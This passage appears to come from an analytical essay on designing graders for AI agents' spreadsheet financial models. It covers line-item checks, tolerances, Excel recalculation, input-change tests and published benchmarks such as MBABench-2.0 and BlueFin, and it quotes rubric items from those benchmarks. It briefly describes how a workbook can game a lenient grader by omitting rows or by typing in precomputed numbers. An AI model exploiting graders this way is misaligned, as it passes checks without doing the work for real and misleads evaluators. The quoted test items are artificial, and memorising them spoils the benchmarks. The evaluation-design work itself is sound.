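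Loans involve other choices that are easy to miss. ICAEW lists the timing of new borrowing, the repayment method and the rule for counting days. The 30/360 rule treats every month as 30 days and every year as 360, while another rule uses the actual number of days and a 365-day year. January's interest on a loan of 300 at 6% would be 1.50 under 30/360 and 1.53 under the other rule. Even "30/360" is ambiguous. According to *Building Financial Accuracy into Spreadsheets* (2008), European and US practice differ for months that do not have 30 days.

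According to the same paper, spreadsheet help screens routinely advised users to divide an annual rate by 12, but UK lenders quote effective rates, which already include compounding. Dividing 6% by 12 gives 0.5% a month, which compounds to 6.17% over a year. If the 6% is an effective rate, the monthly rate should be 0.487%.

### Open choices and departures from instructions

In the small investment, an NPV of 388.53 is wrong because the task puts each cash flow at the end of the year. If the task had not mentioned timing, a workbook that assumed mid-year cash flows and said so would be as defensible as the reference. The workbook could be identical in both cases, so a grader has to judge its timing assumption against the wording of the task.

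Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% of wrong results to misread instructions. Some agents used simple interest when the task specified the Canadian compounding method, and some paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month. A valuation date can cause the same kind of error. Their ten-year daily model requires a company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's NPV function, applied to the model's cash flows, gives the value on 31 December 2026. An agent that reports this figure leaves out 201 days of growth. Simple interest and a December valuation are both legitimate in other models, but these tasks ruled them out.

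Some modeling choices are wrong even when the instructions don't address them. Poeltl and colleagues attribute another 28% of the wrong results to a lack of professional judgment, where an agent failed to do what an expert would do by default. In one case, an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. The comparison is invalid because the two figures measure different things, and mixing real and nominal money is wrong for the same reason.

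Other cases in this group are closer to a choice than an error. Some agents repaid debt only from cash, without drawing on a credit line the company had already arranged. Poeltl and colleagues treat this as an error. Where finance has no uniform convention, they followed what they took to be prevailing practice. They refined the instructions over several rounds to remove ambiguities, but they report no human baseline, so it is unclear how often an independent expert would have made the same choices as the agents they marked as failing.

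A workbook can also break an instruction and still have the right values. The agents in this benchmark receive a file of standards written like a firm's internal guidelines, because public modelling codes leave matters such as sign conventions open. Under these standards, agents must show costs as negative numbers. If an agent enters 600 instead of −600, the answer passes the accuracy check, but the wrong sign counts against it under a separate criterion for sign conventions.

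## Choosing the line items to check

A good line-item check fails when the model is wrong and passes when it is right, however the modeller laid it out. In the small investment, the checks on EBIT and tax fall short of this, because workbook C is correct and has neither row. A designer can find such checks before grading any workbooks, in five steps:

1. List the rows that lead to the headline output.
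2. Remove the rows that a valid alternative can do without.
3. Name the remaining rows in the task, so that every candidate knows to show them.
4. State the unit, date, sign and basis (nominal or real) of each row, and set a tolerance.
5. Build the model a second way and see which checks fail.

### The five steps on the small investment

The candidates are the growth input, the seven line items and NPV. We exclude costs, EBIT and tax because correct workbooks can lack them. Free cash flow can still be checked when the tax layout changes, since C has the same values for it as the reference.

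The choice is less clear for depreciation. C includes it, but another modeller could calculate the yearly tax saving of 50 directly from the outlay. Listing depreciation among the required rows also reminds the candidate to use it. Without that reminder, a careless modeller may forget that depreciation lowers taxable profit and tax the whole of EBITDA, which gives an NPV of 218.18. The growth input can be left out too, because a wrong growth rate shows up in second-year revenue.

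Applying the second step strictly would leave only NPV to check. A workbook can leave out EBITDA because free cash flow here equals 30% of revenue plus 50. It can also leave out free cash flow by discounting its two parts separately. EBITDA after 25% tax (300, 330 and 363) discounts to 818.18, and the tax saving of 50 a year discounts to 124.34. Subtracting the outlay from their total of 942.52 gives the correct NPV of 342.52.

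So the designer has to judge which rows a competent modeller would normally include, and rely on the third step for the exceptions. Once the task asks for free cash flow in each year, a workbook without it is missing something the user requested.

That leaves revenue, EBITDA and free cash flow, which together with NPV give ten values to check. With a tolerance of 2%, the four workbooks from the earlier comparison score as follows.

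| Workbook | Matches among the original 23 cells | Matches among the ten required values |
|---|---|---|
| A (growth rate of 5%) | 9 (39%) | 3 (30%) |
| B (two errors that nearly cancel) | 17 (74%) | 7 (70%) |
| C (another tax layout) | 17 (74%) | 10 (100%) |
| D (inflation-adjusted) | 1 (4%) | 1 (10%) |
| D with three nominal rows added | 10 (43%) | 10 (100%) |

The original list gave B and C the same score, and the shorter list puts C 30 points ahead. However, the shorter list locates B's mistake less precisely. EBITDA passes and free cash flow fails, so the mistake must be between the two, but a grader can't use these checks to tell a wrong tax rate from wrong depreciation.

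D still fails nine of the ten checks. Whether it should fail them depends on the task. If the task doesn't mention inflation, D is a correct model and the grader is wrong to reject it. If the task asks for nominal figures, D's author has to convert the real ones back (339.81 × 1.03 = 350 for first-year free cash flow) and show the result, so a version of D without those rows should fail for ignoring an instruction.

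This list applies only to this task. If the company could also borrow, free cash flow would again be a doubtful item to check, because a workbook built on flows to equity never calculates cash flow before financing.

The second build works best when another modeller makes it from the task without seeing the reference. If a check fails because that modeller made a mistake, the check is working as intended. If the modeller used a different row or read the task differently, the designer should drop the check or reword the task.

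Wang and colleagues did something similar for BigFinanceBench. A second expert recalculated every reference answer and reviewed the rubric, and the logs contain substantive comments or edits on 748 of the 928 questions. This kind of review is good at catching wrong answers but less likely to catch a criterion that fits only one method, because the reviewer may well use the same method as the author.

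### Units, dates, signs and tolerances

For the small investment, the task could ask for each year's revenue, EBITDA and free cash flow in thousands of nominal dollars, and for NPV as of today, assuming cash arrives at the end of each year. This wording would settle most of the open conventions. Sign conventions matter less now because the shorter list no longer includes costs or tax, where modellers' signs differ most.

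Dates are easy to leave vague. The rules for BigFinanceBench ban phrases such as "the latest quarter", because the right answer would change within months. But one published example asks whether Dayforce, a payroll software company, overstated its adjusted EBIT "last year". The rubric gives 2 points for identifying the year as 2024, but an agent attempting the question in 2026 could reasonably look at 2025 instead.

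The tolerance has to be narrow enough to exclude the errors the designer cares about. Another BigFinanceBench question is how much Spotify's executives would receive if a buyer offered $800 a share. The expected total is $23.7 billion, and the rubric accepts anything within 1%. An answer that left out one executive, Gustav Söderström, who would receive $223.7 million, would come to about $23.5 billion and still pass. Almost all the money goes to Daniel Ek, so a tolerance based on the total can hide large mistakes about everyone else. The rubric checks Söderström's payout separately, which would catch the omission.

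Tolerances on intermediate values also have to be tight enough to keep the result within its own tolerance. When an intermediate value had endless decimals, Wang and colleagues had the question writer set a margin and confirm that every value inside it still led to the correct final answer after rounding. In the small investment example, allowing 2% on every check is too loose. Free cash flows that are all 2% too high pass, but they raise the NPV by 18.85, or 5.5%, which fails. To guarantee an NPV within 2%, the free cash flows would have to be within about 0.7%.

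Poeltl and colleagues go almost to the other extreme, accepting a numerical answer only if it rounds to the correct value at the precision the question requires or differs from it by no more than one part in a million. If the small investment's NPV had to be right to two decimals, the 342.19 from rounded discount factors would fail. This strict tolerance is consistent with their rubric, which separately requires modellers to keep full precision until the final output.

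### Testing a rule of thumb: the Udemy question

Wang and colleagues gave their question writers five rules for wording the criteria in a rubric.

| Rule | What it requires | Example for the small investment |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | a yes-or-no answer | "NPV is 342.52", not "values the investment well" |
| Precise | an exact value and period | "year 2 free cash flow is 380", not "calculates free cash flow" |
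| Atomic | one idea per criterion | separate criteria for revenue and EBITDA |
| Self-contained | no reference to other criteria | "year 3 EBITDA is 484", not "subtracts costs from the revenue above" |
| Weighted | 1 to 10 points, with a meaningful share for the final answer | more points for NPV than for first-year revenue |

The rules make a criterion easier to grade consistently. But if a criterion requires free cash flow of 380 and can't refer to any other criterion, a modeller who calculated free cash flow correctly from a wrong revenue figure earns nothing for it.

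To choose which steps belong in the rubric, the writers relied on the 95-of-100 rule of thumb, since none of the five rules covers this choice. The rule of thumb helps them avoid steps that only some methods need. Wang and colleagues give the example of revenue over the last twelve months. One analyst adds up four quarters, while another takes the last annual figure, adds the current year to date and subtracts the same months of the previous year. A criterion that checks for one analyst's intermediate figures would penalize the other.

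Wang and colleagues did not attempt a proper test of the threshold, which would require many analysts. If ten analysts answered a question and all included a step, that would prove little, because a step that only 85% of analysts use has a one-in-five chance of appearing in all ten answers. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 95% of analysts include a step takes 59 analysts, all of whom must include it.

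One counterexample is enough to show that a step isn't necessary, though, and the Udemy question has one. The rubric follows the most obvious route, through retained and closing revenue:

| Criterion | Printed points | Met by the short route below |
|---|---|---|
| Current revenue is $527.20 million | 1 | yes |
| Retention rate is 97% | 3 | yes |
| Retained revenue is current revenue × retention rate | 2 | no |
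| Retained revenue is $511.38 million | 5 | no |
| New customers add $25 million | 1 | yes |
| Closing revenue is retained revenue plus new revenue | 2 | no |
| Closing revenue is $536.38 million | 5 | no |
| The increase is $9.18 million | 1 | no |
| Growth is 1.74% | 10 | yes |

An analyst can get the growth rate without calculating retained or closing revenue. New customers add 25/527.2, or 4.74%, and lost business subtracts 3%, which leaves 1.74%. On a literal reading of the rubric, this answer earns 15 of the 30 points listed. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this method, and the score comes from applying their rubric by hand.

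The paper gives the rubric's total as 32 points, but the nine printed weights add up to 30. The difference comes from the $9.18 million increase, which is worth 1 point in the printed rubric but 3 in the record of a successful attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. With a total of 32, the short route earns 47% and the long route with the last division wrong earns 69%, so a wrong answer can score well above a correct one.

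The question is loosely worded and may also ask for the increase in dollars. An analyst who read it that way would add the $9.18 million increase, and the short route would then earn 18 of 32 points (56%), still less than the wrong answer earns. A lenient judge might also treat the skipped steps as implied. Scores can depend heavily on presentation. In Claude's successful attempt, the calculation returned the closing revenue, the increase and the growth rate, but not the retained revenue. Claude earned the 5 points for the retained revenue of $511.38 million only because its final answer wrote out the multiplication.

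The Dayforce rubric has a similar problem. It gives 2 points for concluding that more searching is needed to find out what one amortization figure includes. An analyst who opened the right filing first would have no reason to conclude that.

The Udemy question could easily be fixed by asking for retained revenue and closing revenue as well as the growth rate. The short route would then give an incomplete answer, and nobody would have to guess what 95 experts would do.

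### Explicit questions and house standards in MBABench-2.0

Poeltl and colleagues built their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, on this principle. Each task comes in a workbook with instructions, assumptions and a sheet of questions with blank answer cells. Each question has a single definitive answer, and agents can arrange the model as they like as long as it produces the requested values. For most tasks, the grader therefore doesn't need to check whether a workbook has an EBIT row.

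Every agent receives questions that specify what to report and a file, called the house standards, that sets many of the conventions. Amounts are in millions of dollars unless the instructions specify otherwise. Periods follow the company's fiscal year, or the calendar year if the task doesn't specify one. In discounting calculations, a part-year is the actual number of days divided by 365. The task's instructions override the standards if the two conflict. Poeltl and colleagues keep the grading rubric secret, so agents don't know the criteria beyond these questions and conventions.

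For the small investment, a house standard could specify nominal figures, so D's author would know to add nominal rows. A firm that commissions many models has to write such a standard only once.

The choice of questions matters in DayMonthYear, the ten-year daily model, where a cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January. An agent that works out the yearly cost and divides it by 12 gets $3,041.67 for every month. A check on the yearly total passes both versions, and so does a check on January with a 2% tolerance, because the January figures differ by only 1.9%. A check on February, where the correct figure is $2,800, would catch the error. Poeltl and colleagues drew their questions at random from the main results and periods, which spreads them across the model but doesn't target errors like this one. With 130 questions, the task probably catches most such errors anyway.

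Agents can misunderstand which value they are being asked for. When asked about the company's share capital and additional paid-in capital (the money that shareholders have put in), seven agents answered 933.6 million, which was the balance at a given date. The correct answer was 26.4 million, the cash-flow movement, or the amount that came in over the period. In the small investment, a request for "equipment, year 1" would be ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean the equipment's book value at the end of the year (400) or the movement during the year (200 of depreciation).

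Poeltl and colleagues classify the seven answers as misreadings. They may be right, but the wording should be rechecked when seven agents give the same wrong number. A shared weakness is also plausible, because the whole benchmark uses only eight underlying models and the agents are therefore not independent.

Ambiguity matters more in this benchmark because a single wrong answer fails the accuracy criterion for the whole task. If each of the 130 questions had a 1% chance of being ambiguous, there would be a 73% chance that at least one was. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 correctly. Its success shows that the wording is at least clear enough to follow.

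### What the remedies cost

Requiring specific lines, as MBABench-2.0 does, is the simplest way to avoid penalizing valid alternatives. It takes the designer little extra effort and usually adds only a few rows to the workbook. The main drawback is that it reveals part of the solution. Poeltl and colleagues criticize benchmarks that supply most of a workbook's structure, because designing that structure is a large part of a modeller's job. A list of ten values reveals much less than a template does, but including depreciation in the list would reveal one of the few traps in the small investment.

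The required rows may also not feed into the headline result. D's author could calculate the NPV separately in real terms and add correct nominal rows at the bottom of the sheet. All ten values would match, but the nine line-item checks would no longer test how the workbook calculated its NPV.

Sometimes the task deliberately leaves a convention open to test whether the modeller makes a sensible choice. The grader can then accept several values for the same check. With the loan of 300, it could accept interest of 18, 12 and 6 on the opening balance, or 15, 9 and 3 on the average balance. If it checks each year separately, eight combinations get full marks, but only two use one method throughout. The other six, such as 18, 9 and 6, mix the two methods.

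Accepting alternatives cell by cell can also hide a serious error. First-year tax is 50 in a workbook that uses WACC and 45.50 in one that uses flows to equity, so a grader might accept either. But a modeller who puts 45.50 into a WACC workbook counts the tax saving on interest twice, once in the cash flows and again in the discount rate. Doing this in all three years raises the NPV from 350.70 to about 358, and every tax check still passes. The accepted values need to be grouped into complete models, so that choosing one value determines the others.

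A grader can allow for different modelling choices by comparing the candidate with several reference workbooks and keeping the best score. A candidate that mixes methods can't match any of them completely. Building the references takes a lot of work, though. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that DayMonthYear takes an experienced modeller about nine hours, and their hardest task 33. Each modelling choice also multiplies the number of references needed. Two ways of calculating interest, two assumptions about when cash arrives and three theories about the risk of the tax savings make twelve combinations.

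One workbook with switches can produce all twelve, so the work is manageable when the alternatives are conventions. Switches help less with layouts like C, which need different rows. The best-score rule also gives a wrong workbook more chances to match one of the references. Even a long list of references covers only the alternatives that someone thought of.

Leaving absent lines unscored requires no foresight. C has 17 of the original 23 cells, all correct, so it would score 100%. D's score would barely rise, because most of its rows have the same names but different values.

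The flaw appears when B's author deletes the tax and free cash flow rows and puts those calculations inside the NPV formula. The six failing cells disappear, the NPV still passes, and B's score rises from 74% to 100%. A workbook containing only a correct NPV would also get full marks, so candidates who know the rule do best by showing as few line items as possible.

Poeltl and colleagues avoid this by deciding which criteria apply before any grading. Of the 129 criteria in their rubric, 36 apply only to some models, such as those with several business units or a circular reference. Each task's author marks the ones that apply, and the other criteria in the same category take over the weight of those that don't. An agent gains nothing by omitting a row, because its workbook doesn't affect which criteria apply. The same approach would work for line items, but the task's author would have to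 know which rows a valid model might omit, and the remedy was meant to avoid that problem.

A judge model, like the two that graded BigFinanceBench, can assess alternatives that nobody listed. In *MBABench*, the predecessor of MBABench-2.0, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) told their judge to accept workbooks that differed from the reference in structure and logic, as long as they satisfied the rubric. In one workbook, an agent calculated EBITDA for the last twelve months by adding up the wrong four quarters, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the answer still matched. The judge detected the error, which a comparison of values would have missed.

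The drawback of using a judge is that it is sometimes wrong. Yen and colleagues compared its results with 408 expert annotations and found 92% agreement. The annotations also covered things like formatting and formula style, so the 92% doesn't show how reliably the judge would accept a correct but unusual model like D.

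## Finding the values and checking that formulas produce them

A program has to find the ten values chosen for the small investment (revenue, EBITDA and free cash flow in each year, plus NPV) in the candidate's workbook. It opens the file, recalculates the formulas, locates each value, converts units and signs where necessary, and compares the result with the reference. An error in any step before the comparison can cause a correct workbook to fail.

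### Recalculating the workbook

An Excel file stores each formula along with the result from the last time a spreadsheet program calculated it. A grader that reads the file without recalculating it gets the stored result. Agents often edit workbooks with Python code, which can write a formula without calculating it, so the stored result may be missing or out of date. Suppose an agent builds the small investment with a tax rate of 19%, then corrects the rate to 25% in code. The formulas now give an NPV of 342.52, but the file may still contain the old 378.14, in which case a grader that doesn't recalculate would fail a correct workbook.

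Some agents often don't recalculate their own work. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on finance tasks in spreadsheets and gave each a recalculation tool. GPT-5.5 used it on every task and Claude Opus 4.7 on 75% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 used it on fewer than half.

In Spreadsheet-RL, Chi and colleagues recalculate every workbook before they score it. The verifier, which calculates the training reward, runs on a separate Windows server. It opens the agent's file in Microsoft Excel, recalculates and saves it, and then compares the answer cells with the reference. Because large workbooks can take a long time, the training program submits the file, gets a job number and retrieves the result later, without keeping a connection open.

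Chi and colleagues considered several alternatives to Excel, since doing without it would be simpler. They rejected LibreOffice, a free office suite, because it lacks some of Excel's functions and handles others slightly differently. Two Python libraries that calculate formulas without a spreadsheet program had similar problems and were slower on large workbooks. One covers 483 of 536 Excel functions, and the other has documented differences in several functions, including YEARFRAC, which expresses the time between two dates as a fraction of a year. A loan model might use YEARFRAC in every interest cell, so a small difference there would affect most of the workbook.

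Vals AI also recalculates in Excel, while Kundurthy and colleagues use LibreOffice. The small investment needs only basic arithmetic and the NPV and IRR functions, so any of these programs should give the same values. For a larger model, a designer can recalculate the reference workbook in two programs and check whether any cell's value differs.

If a model contains a deliberate circular reference, such as interest on an average balance, Excel solves it only when the user has turned on iterative calculation. Kundurthy and colleagues turn on the equivalent setting in LibreOffice. A model whose formulas discount to today's date gives a different NPV each day, so the task should state a valuation date.

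### Four ways to locate a value

In a template task, the agent fills in a workbook whose rows and columns already exist, so the grader can use fixed addresses. Second-year tax is always in D15, for example. Fixed addresses fail if the agent inserts a row. Suppose the agent fills in the small investment correctly but adds a blank row above revenue. The grader then reads revenue from the cell meant for costs, and costs from the cell meant for EBITDA. Only two of the 23 checks pass: the growth rate, which is above the new row, and first-year EBIT, whose cell now holds the first-year depreciation of 200, which matches the correct EBIT. The template's author can prevent this by giving each graded cell a name in Excel, because the name stays with the cell when rows move.

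A grader that checks only fixed cell addresses can also miss damage elsewhere in the workbook. Tracelight (2026), a company that sells a spreadsheet agent, had its own product and two competitors complete partly built models, and scored only the cells they had to fill in. When it checked the rest of each file, it found that GPT-5.5 had changed about 65% more unrelated cells than Tracelight's agent had. Because Tracelight was testing its own product, this is weak evidence about which agent is better, but it does show that the score missed unwanted changes. A grader can catch them by comparing every cell outside the task with the original file.

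Designated answer cells give the agent more freedom, because only the results have to be in a specified range. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, compares only that range, a rule that Chi and colleagues adopted. The question sheets in MBABench-2.0 also work this way. But the answer cell is separate from the model, so an agent can calculate free cash flow correctly and copy the wrong row into the answer sheet, or calculate NPV outside the workbook and type 342.52 as the answer.

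A program can instead search for a cell containing a label such as "free cash flow" and read the numbers to its right. This works for a from-scratch task without a separate answer sheet, but it misses a row called "FCF" or "cash after tax" unless someone has listed those names. Duplicate labels are a worse problem, because a program that takes the first match may mark a correct model wrong. Workbook D with the added nominal rows, for example, has two rows for free cash flow, one starting at 339.81 and the other at 350. The task can prescribe exact labels, such as "Free cash flow (nominal)", and the program can flag a workbook for review when it finds no match or more than one.

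The most flexible option is a judge model with spreadsheet tools. Kundurthy and colleagues give their judge the same 20 tools as the agents, including ones for reading ranges, running code and recalculating. For one criterion, the judge checks whether 2031 revenue on the "Operating Model" sheet is within 2% of $10,342 million. It finds the cell, answers yes or no, and cites the cells it looked at. A judge can recognize "turnover" as revenue and tell nominal rows from real ones, which a label search can't do reliably.

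The BlueFin judge agreed closely with human experts overall, but a judge can choose the wrong row, or a different row on a second run. A designer can use the judge only to find the cell, and have a program read that cell and do the comparison. The judge can still pick the wrong cell, but it can't misread the number or apply the tolerance incorrectly, and a reviewer can quickly check which cell it chose.

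### Putting values into the same form

Chi and colleagues take their conversion rules from SpreadsheetBench. The verifier rounds numbers to two decimals, converts numeric text to numbers, changes dates to Excel's count of days, and treats an empty cell and empty text as the same. After that, the two values must match exactly.

Rounding to two decimals is very strict for some cells and loose for others. The small investment's NPV, stated in dollars as 342,524.42, has to be right to the cent, while a tax rate of 25.4% (stored as 0.254) passes as 25%. Converting text to numbers can also hide a fault. If second-year revenue is the text "1100" rather than the number, it matches the reference, but Excel's SUM function would leave it out of a total.

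Signs and units need more care, because a generous conversion can hide real errors. When Kundurthy and colleagues looked through low-scoring attempts, they found four common causes of wrong values:

- adding a cash outflow that should be subtracted
- putting figures in the wrong period
- entering 5% as 5.0
- confusing the start and end of a period when discounting

A grader that treats 5.0 and 0.05 as equivalent would miss a percentage that is wrong by a factor of 100. Ignoring the sign of costs is safer if the grader also checks a net figure such as EBITDA. If a modeller adds first-year costs of 600 to revenue of 1,000 instead of subtracting them, the cost row still looks right, but EBITDA is 1,600 instead of 400.

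### Templates and blank workbooks in the Excel Modeling Benchmark

Vals AI sets each task in its Excel Modeling Benchmark in two modes, template and scratch. An expert builds the complete model, then deletes its values and formulas to make the template. In template mode, the score is the share of graded cells that match the expert's. In scratch mode, the agent gets the same instructions without the template, and a judge model grades the result against a rubric. The rubric's checks cover numbers, whether formulas use the right inputs, and presentation, such as number formats and source citations. The score is the share of checks passed.

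The benchmark has 103 tasks, and the published scores come from 51 that Vals AI keeps private. The table shows results for six systems on version 1.0, as of 20 October 2026. The last three columns break down the scratch results by type of check.

| System | Template | Scratch | Numerical | Formula | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 80.8% | 72.6% | 64% | 89% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.8% | 69.1% | 60% | 89% | 87% |
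| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.3% | 53.5% | 69% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.8% | 66.8% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Grok 4.6 | 54.7% | 70.8% | 63% | 87% | 80% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.3% | 67.3% | 60% | 85% | 75% |

Most systems score higher when they build a model from scratch than when they use a template. Grok 4.5 scores 29 points lower with a template, though Claude Fable 5.1 scores 8.2 points higher. Vals AI attributes the lower template scores to the template's rigid structure, since a value counts only if it is in the same cell as the expert's.

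The two modes also measure different things, so layout can't be the whole explanation. Workbook A, with its growth rate of 5%, has the same layout as the reference, and 39% of its cells match. Suppose a scratch rubric for the small investment had ten numerical checks (one for each required value), ten formula checks and ten presentation checks. A would pass three of the numerical checks and, if its formatting were flawless, all the others. Its score would be 23 out of 30, or 77%, which is 38 percentage points higher than its cell-matching score with no difference in layout.

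A template also helps the agent by showing which rows to include. The difference between the modes therefore reflects that help, any penalty for misplaced values, and the change in what Vals AI counts. For Claude Fable 5.1, the help may outweigh the penalty.

In the numerical checks alone, Grok 4.5 passes 60% when working from scratch, just 4 points fewer than Claude Fable 5.1, but is 42.5 points behind when given a template. Grok 4.5 evidently has particular difficulty with templates, but the scores don't show whether it puts correct values in the wrong cells, leaves cells empty or makes more errors when it has to follow someone else's structure.

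The breakdown may also leave out some failed attempts. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the best numerical result of any system on the leaderboard, yet its overall scratch score of 53.5% is lower than its result on each of the three types of check. This may be because attempts without a usable workbook count as zero in the overall score but do not appear in the breakdown.

Vals AI could isolate the effect of layout by scoring the same scratch workbook twice. An expert would find the agent's version of each graded cell, and the grader would count the matches once requiring the same cell address and once ignoring it. Any difference between the two scores would come entirely from where the agent put the values.

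Version 1.1 has since replaced the judge, GPT 5.4 Mini, with GPT-6 Luna. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), updated on 25 November, ranks a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, first on this version with 77.4%. The overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved by about 0.2 points or less, but an agent called Wonder rose from 67.1% to 72.5%. The index doesn't separate the two modes, so it is unclear how much of that rise came from the new judge.

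### Typed-in numbers

A cell can contain the right value but no formula. Suppose an AI builds a fifth workbook, E, by calculating the whole model in Python and typing the results into the spreadsheet. All 23 cells match the reference. But the company can't use E to find the NPV at a discount rate of 12%, because changing the rate changes nothing else.

A grader could require every calculated cell to contain a formula, but `=300+42.52` would pass even though it contains only typed-in numbers. Tracelight compares each formula with the one in the reference workbook, so a correct number typed in by hand scores zero. Applied literally, this rule would also reject EBITDA calculated as 40% of revenue instead of revenue less costs. Like matching line items, it can reject valid alternatives, and the problem is probably worse here because there are usually several ways to write a formula even when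 the layout is fixed.

Kundurthy and colleagues ask their judge to accept any valid method. Under one of their criteria, the modeller can calculate an investor's ownership share directly or subtract the other party's share from 1. This avoids rejecting good formulas, but someone still has to read and understand each one.

The input-change test doesn't require reading any formulas. The grader copies the workbook, changes the value in an input cell, recalculates, and compares the output with the reference workbook's output after the same change. With the discount rate at 12%, the reference NPV falls to 309.40. E still shows 342.52, about 11% too high, so it fails.

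The input change has to move the correct result by more than the grading tolerance. Raising the discount rate from 10% to 10.1% lowers the reference NPV only to 340.82, so E's unchanged 342.52 would still pass with a tolerance of 2%.

The input the grader changes also has to affect the line being checked. Suppose a modeller types in the tax row as numbers (50, 60 and 71) and uses formulas everywhere else. If the grader changes the discount rate to 12%, the workbook still gives the correct NPV of 309.40, because tax doesn't depend on the discount rate. If the grader sets the tax rate to 30% instead, the NPV stays at 342.52 when it should be 312.85, and the workbook fails the test.

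### Choosing which input to change

Workbook B uses formulas throughout, and its two errors (the 19% tax rate and the misplaced outlay) nearly cancel out with the original inputs. Whether an input-change test exposes them depends on which input is changed and to what value.

| Change | Reference NPV | NPV in B | Difference | Result with 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 342.52 | 343.76 | +0.4% | passes |
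| growth rate to 5% | 305.90 | 307.80 | +0.6% | passes |
| discount rate to 12% | 309.40 | 306.89 | −0.8% | passes |
| discount rate to 15% | 263.24 | 257.19 | −2.3% | fails |
| discount rate to 0% | 543.00 | 586.44 | +8.0% | fails |
| tax rate to 30% | 312.85 | 284.41 | −9.1% | fails |
| outlay to 900 | 104.70 | 113.99 | +8.9% | fails |

Setting the tax rate to 30% overwrites B's 19% and removes the tax error. Only the misplaced outlay remains, which makes the NPV too low by a factor of exactly 1.10. With a discount rate of zero, discounting by an extra year makes no difference, so the remaining error comes entirely from tax.

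Raising the discount rate to 12% leaves both mistakes in place, and they still largely cancel. The grader could still catch B by comparing the change in NPV instead of its new level. B's NPV falls by 36.87 and the reference's by 33.12, a difference of 11%. This test is more sensitive, but small, harmless differences between the two NPVs are also larger relative to the change than to the level, so it needs a looser tolerance.

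A correct model can also fail an input-change test if the grader changes the wrong input. Workbook D discounts inflation-adjusted cash flows at a real rate of 6.80%. If D has an input cell for that rate and the grader enters 12%, the NPV is 257.96, far below the 309.40 the grader expects. D's result is correct, but the reference's input is a nominal rate, and a real rate of 12% corresponds to a nominal rate of 15.36% when inflation is 3%. Graders therefore need to locate inputs as carefully as outputs. The simplest solution is for the task to specify labelled input cells for the nominal discount rate, tax rate, growth rate and outlay.

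The reference workbook must also calculate correctly with the new values. It applies a flat 25% tax rate, which can be wrong in a loss year, so a model that handled tax more carefully would fail if the grader lowered revenue enough to cause a loss.

### Input-change tests in BlueFin

BlueFin has 131 tasks. The agent builds a workbook in 10 of them and modifies one in 82. A judge grades these 92 tasks against 3,225 yes-or-no criteria, which Kundurthy and colleagues divide into six types. The other 39 tasks are questions about existing workbooks, each with a single correct answer. The pass rates below are for the five systems on 75 of the modification tasks.

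| Type | Criteria | What the judge checks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula correctness | 1,082 | a formula does the intended calculation by any valid method | 49–68% |
| Output validation | 765 | a value is close enough to the reference | 20–48% |
| Perturbation | 468 | an output is right after an input changes | 15–37% |
| Model integration | 383 | a value links to its source instead of being typed in or recalculated | 49–61% |
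| Presentation | 334 | labels and formats follow conventions | 38–67% |
| Pitfalls | 193 | the workbook avoids defects such as error values, which lose points | 21–49% |

A separate section for structural completeness was considered but left out after early trials because it rewarded agents for copying one template and penalized valid alternatives.

Most output criteria in the published examples, and many of the perturbation criteria (the benchmark's name for input-change tests), allow 2% either way. One perturbation criterion requires a share price within 2% of $255.11 after a company valuation is switched from its base case to an optimistic case. A switch like this changes many assumptions at once, so it tests more links than changing a single rate, but a failure is harder to trace. Vals AI also checks some of its models in every case that such a switch offers.

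Some tolerances are looser. Another criterion changes one partner's share of an investment from 5% to 10% and accepts an IRR within 5 percentage points of 56.1%. If the IRR before the change was already between 51.1% and 61.1%, a model with that IRR typed in instead of calculated would still pass.

The expected values also need checking. Kundurthy and colleagues illustrate these criteria with an example in which raising a discount rate from 8.5% to 10% is expected to increase a company's value from $3,820 million to $4,205 million. In an ordinary valuation, a higher discount rate lowers the value. This is probably a slip in the illustration, but a real criterion with the same error would fail correct models. A designer can avoid such errors by making the change in the reference workbook and recording the result.

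All five systems did best on formula criteria, worse on output values and worst on input changes, with average pass rates of about 60%, 40% and 29%. This pattern is more reliable than the paper's comparisons between individual systems, which are inconsistent. In the text, GPT-5.5 is 9.9 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on formula criteria, but in the chart of the modification tasks it is 5.5 points behind.

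A formula can pass its check while its result fails, because the formula may use a wrong value from another cell. Vals AI gives the same explanation for its own results, where formula checks also pass far more often than numerical checks.

An input-change criterion passes only if the output changes to a specific new value, so it usually fails if the output was already wrong before the change. The 29% therefore doesn't mean that 71% of the tested outputs had typed-in numbers or broken links behind them. The output and input-change criteria don't cover exactly the same cells, but if they did, just over 70% of the correct outputs would also have responded correctly, and most of the failures would come from outputs that were wrong to begin with.

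Workbook A can fail a test even though its formulas are correct, because its growth rate of 5% is wrong. When the grader sets the discount rate to 12%, A's NPV is 274.49, about 11% below the reference. If the grader sets the growth rate to 15% instead, the new value replaces A's only mistake, and both A and the reference give 380.28.

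## Errors that carry forward from one line to the next

Workbook A has one mistake, its 5% growth rate, but it fails 14 of the 23 checks. The other 13 failures are carried-forward errors, values that are wrong only because the workbook calculated them correctly from an earlier wrong value. Second-year revenue of 1,050 is correct for 5% growth, and every later figure follows from it.

The share of failed cells grows with the number of years modeled. If the investment ran for ten years instead of three, the same typed number would cause 56 of 72 cells to fail, or 78% instead of 61%.

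A reviewer can't tell from a list of failed cells how many mistakes there are. Suppose workbook A also had the outlay inside Excel's NPV function. The NPV would fall from 305.90 to 278.09, but that cell already fails, so the list of 14 failures would stay the same. Workbook B's list is misleading in another way, because it includes tax and free cash flow but leaves out NPV, the cell with B's second mistake.

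Starting from the earliest failed cell is sensible, and it finds the growth rate in A and the tax error in B. But to find any other errors further down, the grader has to know what each later cell should contain given the figures before it.

### Own-figure marking in accountancy examinations

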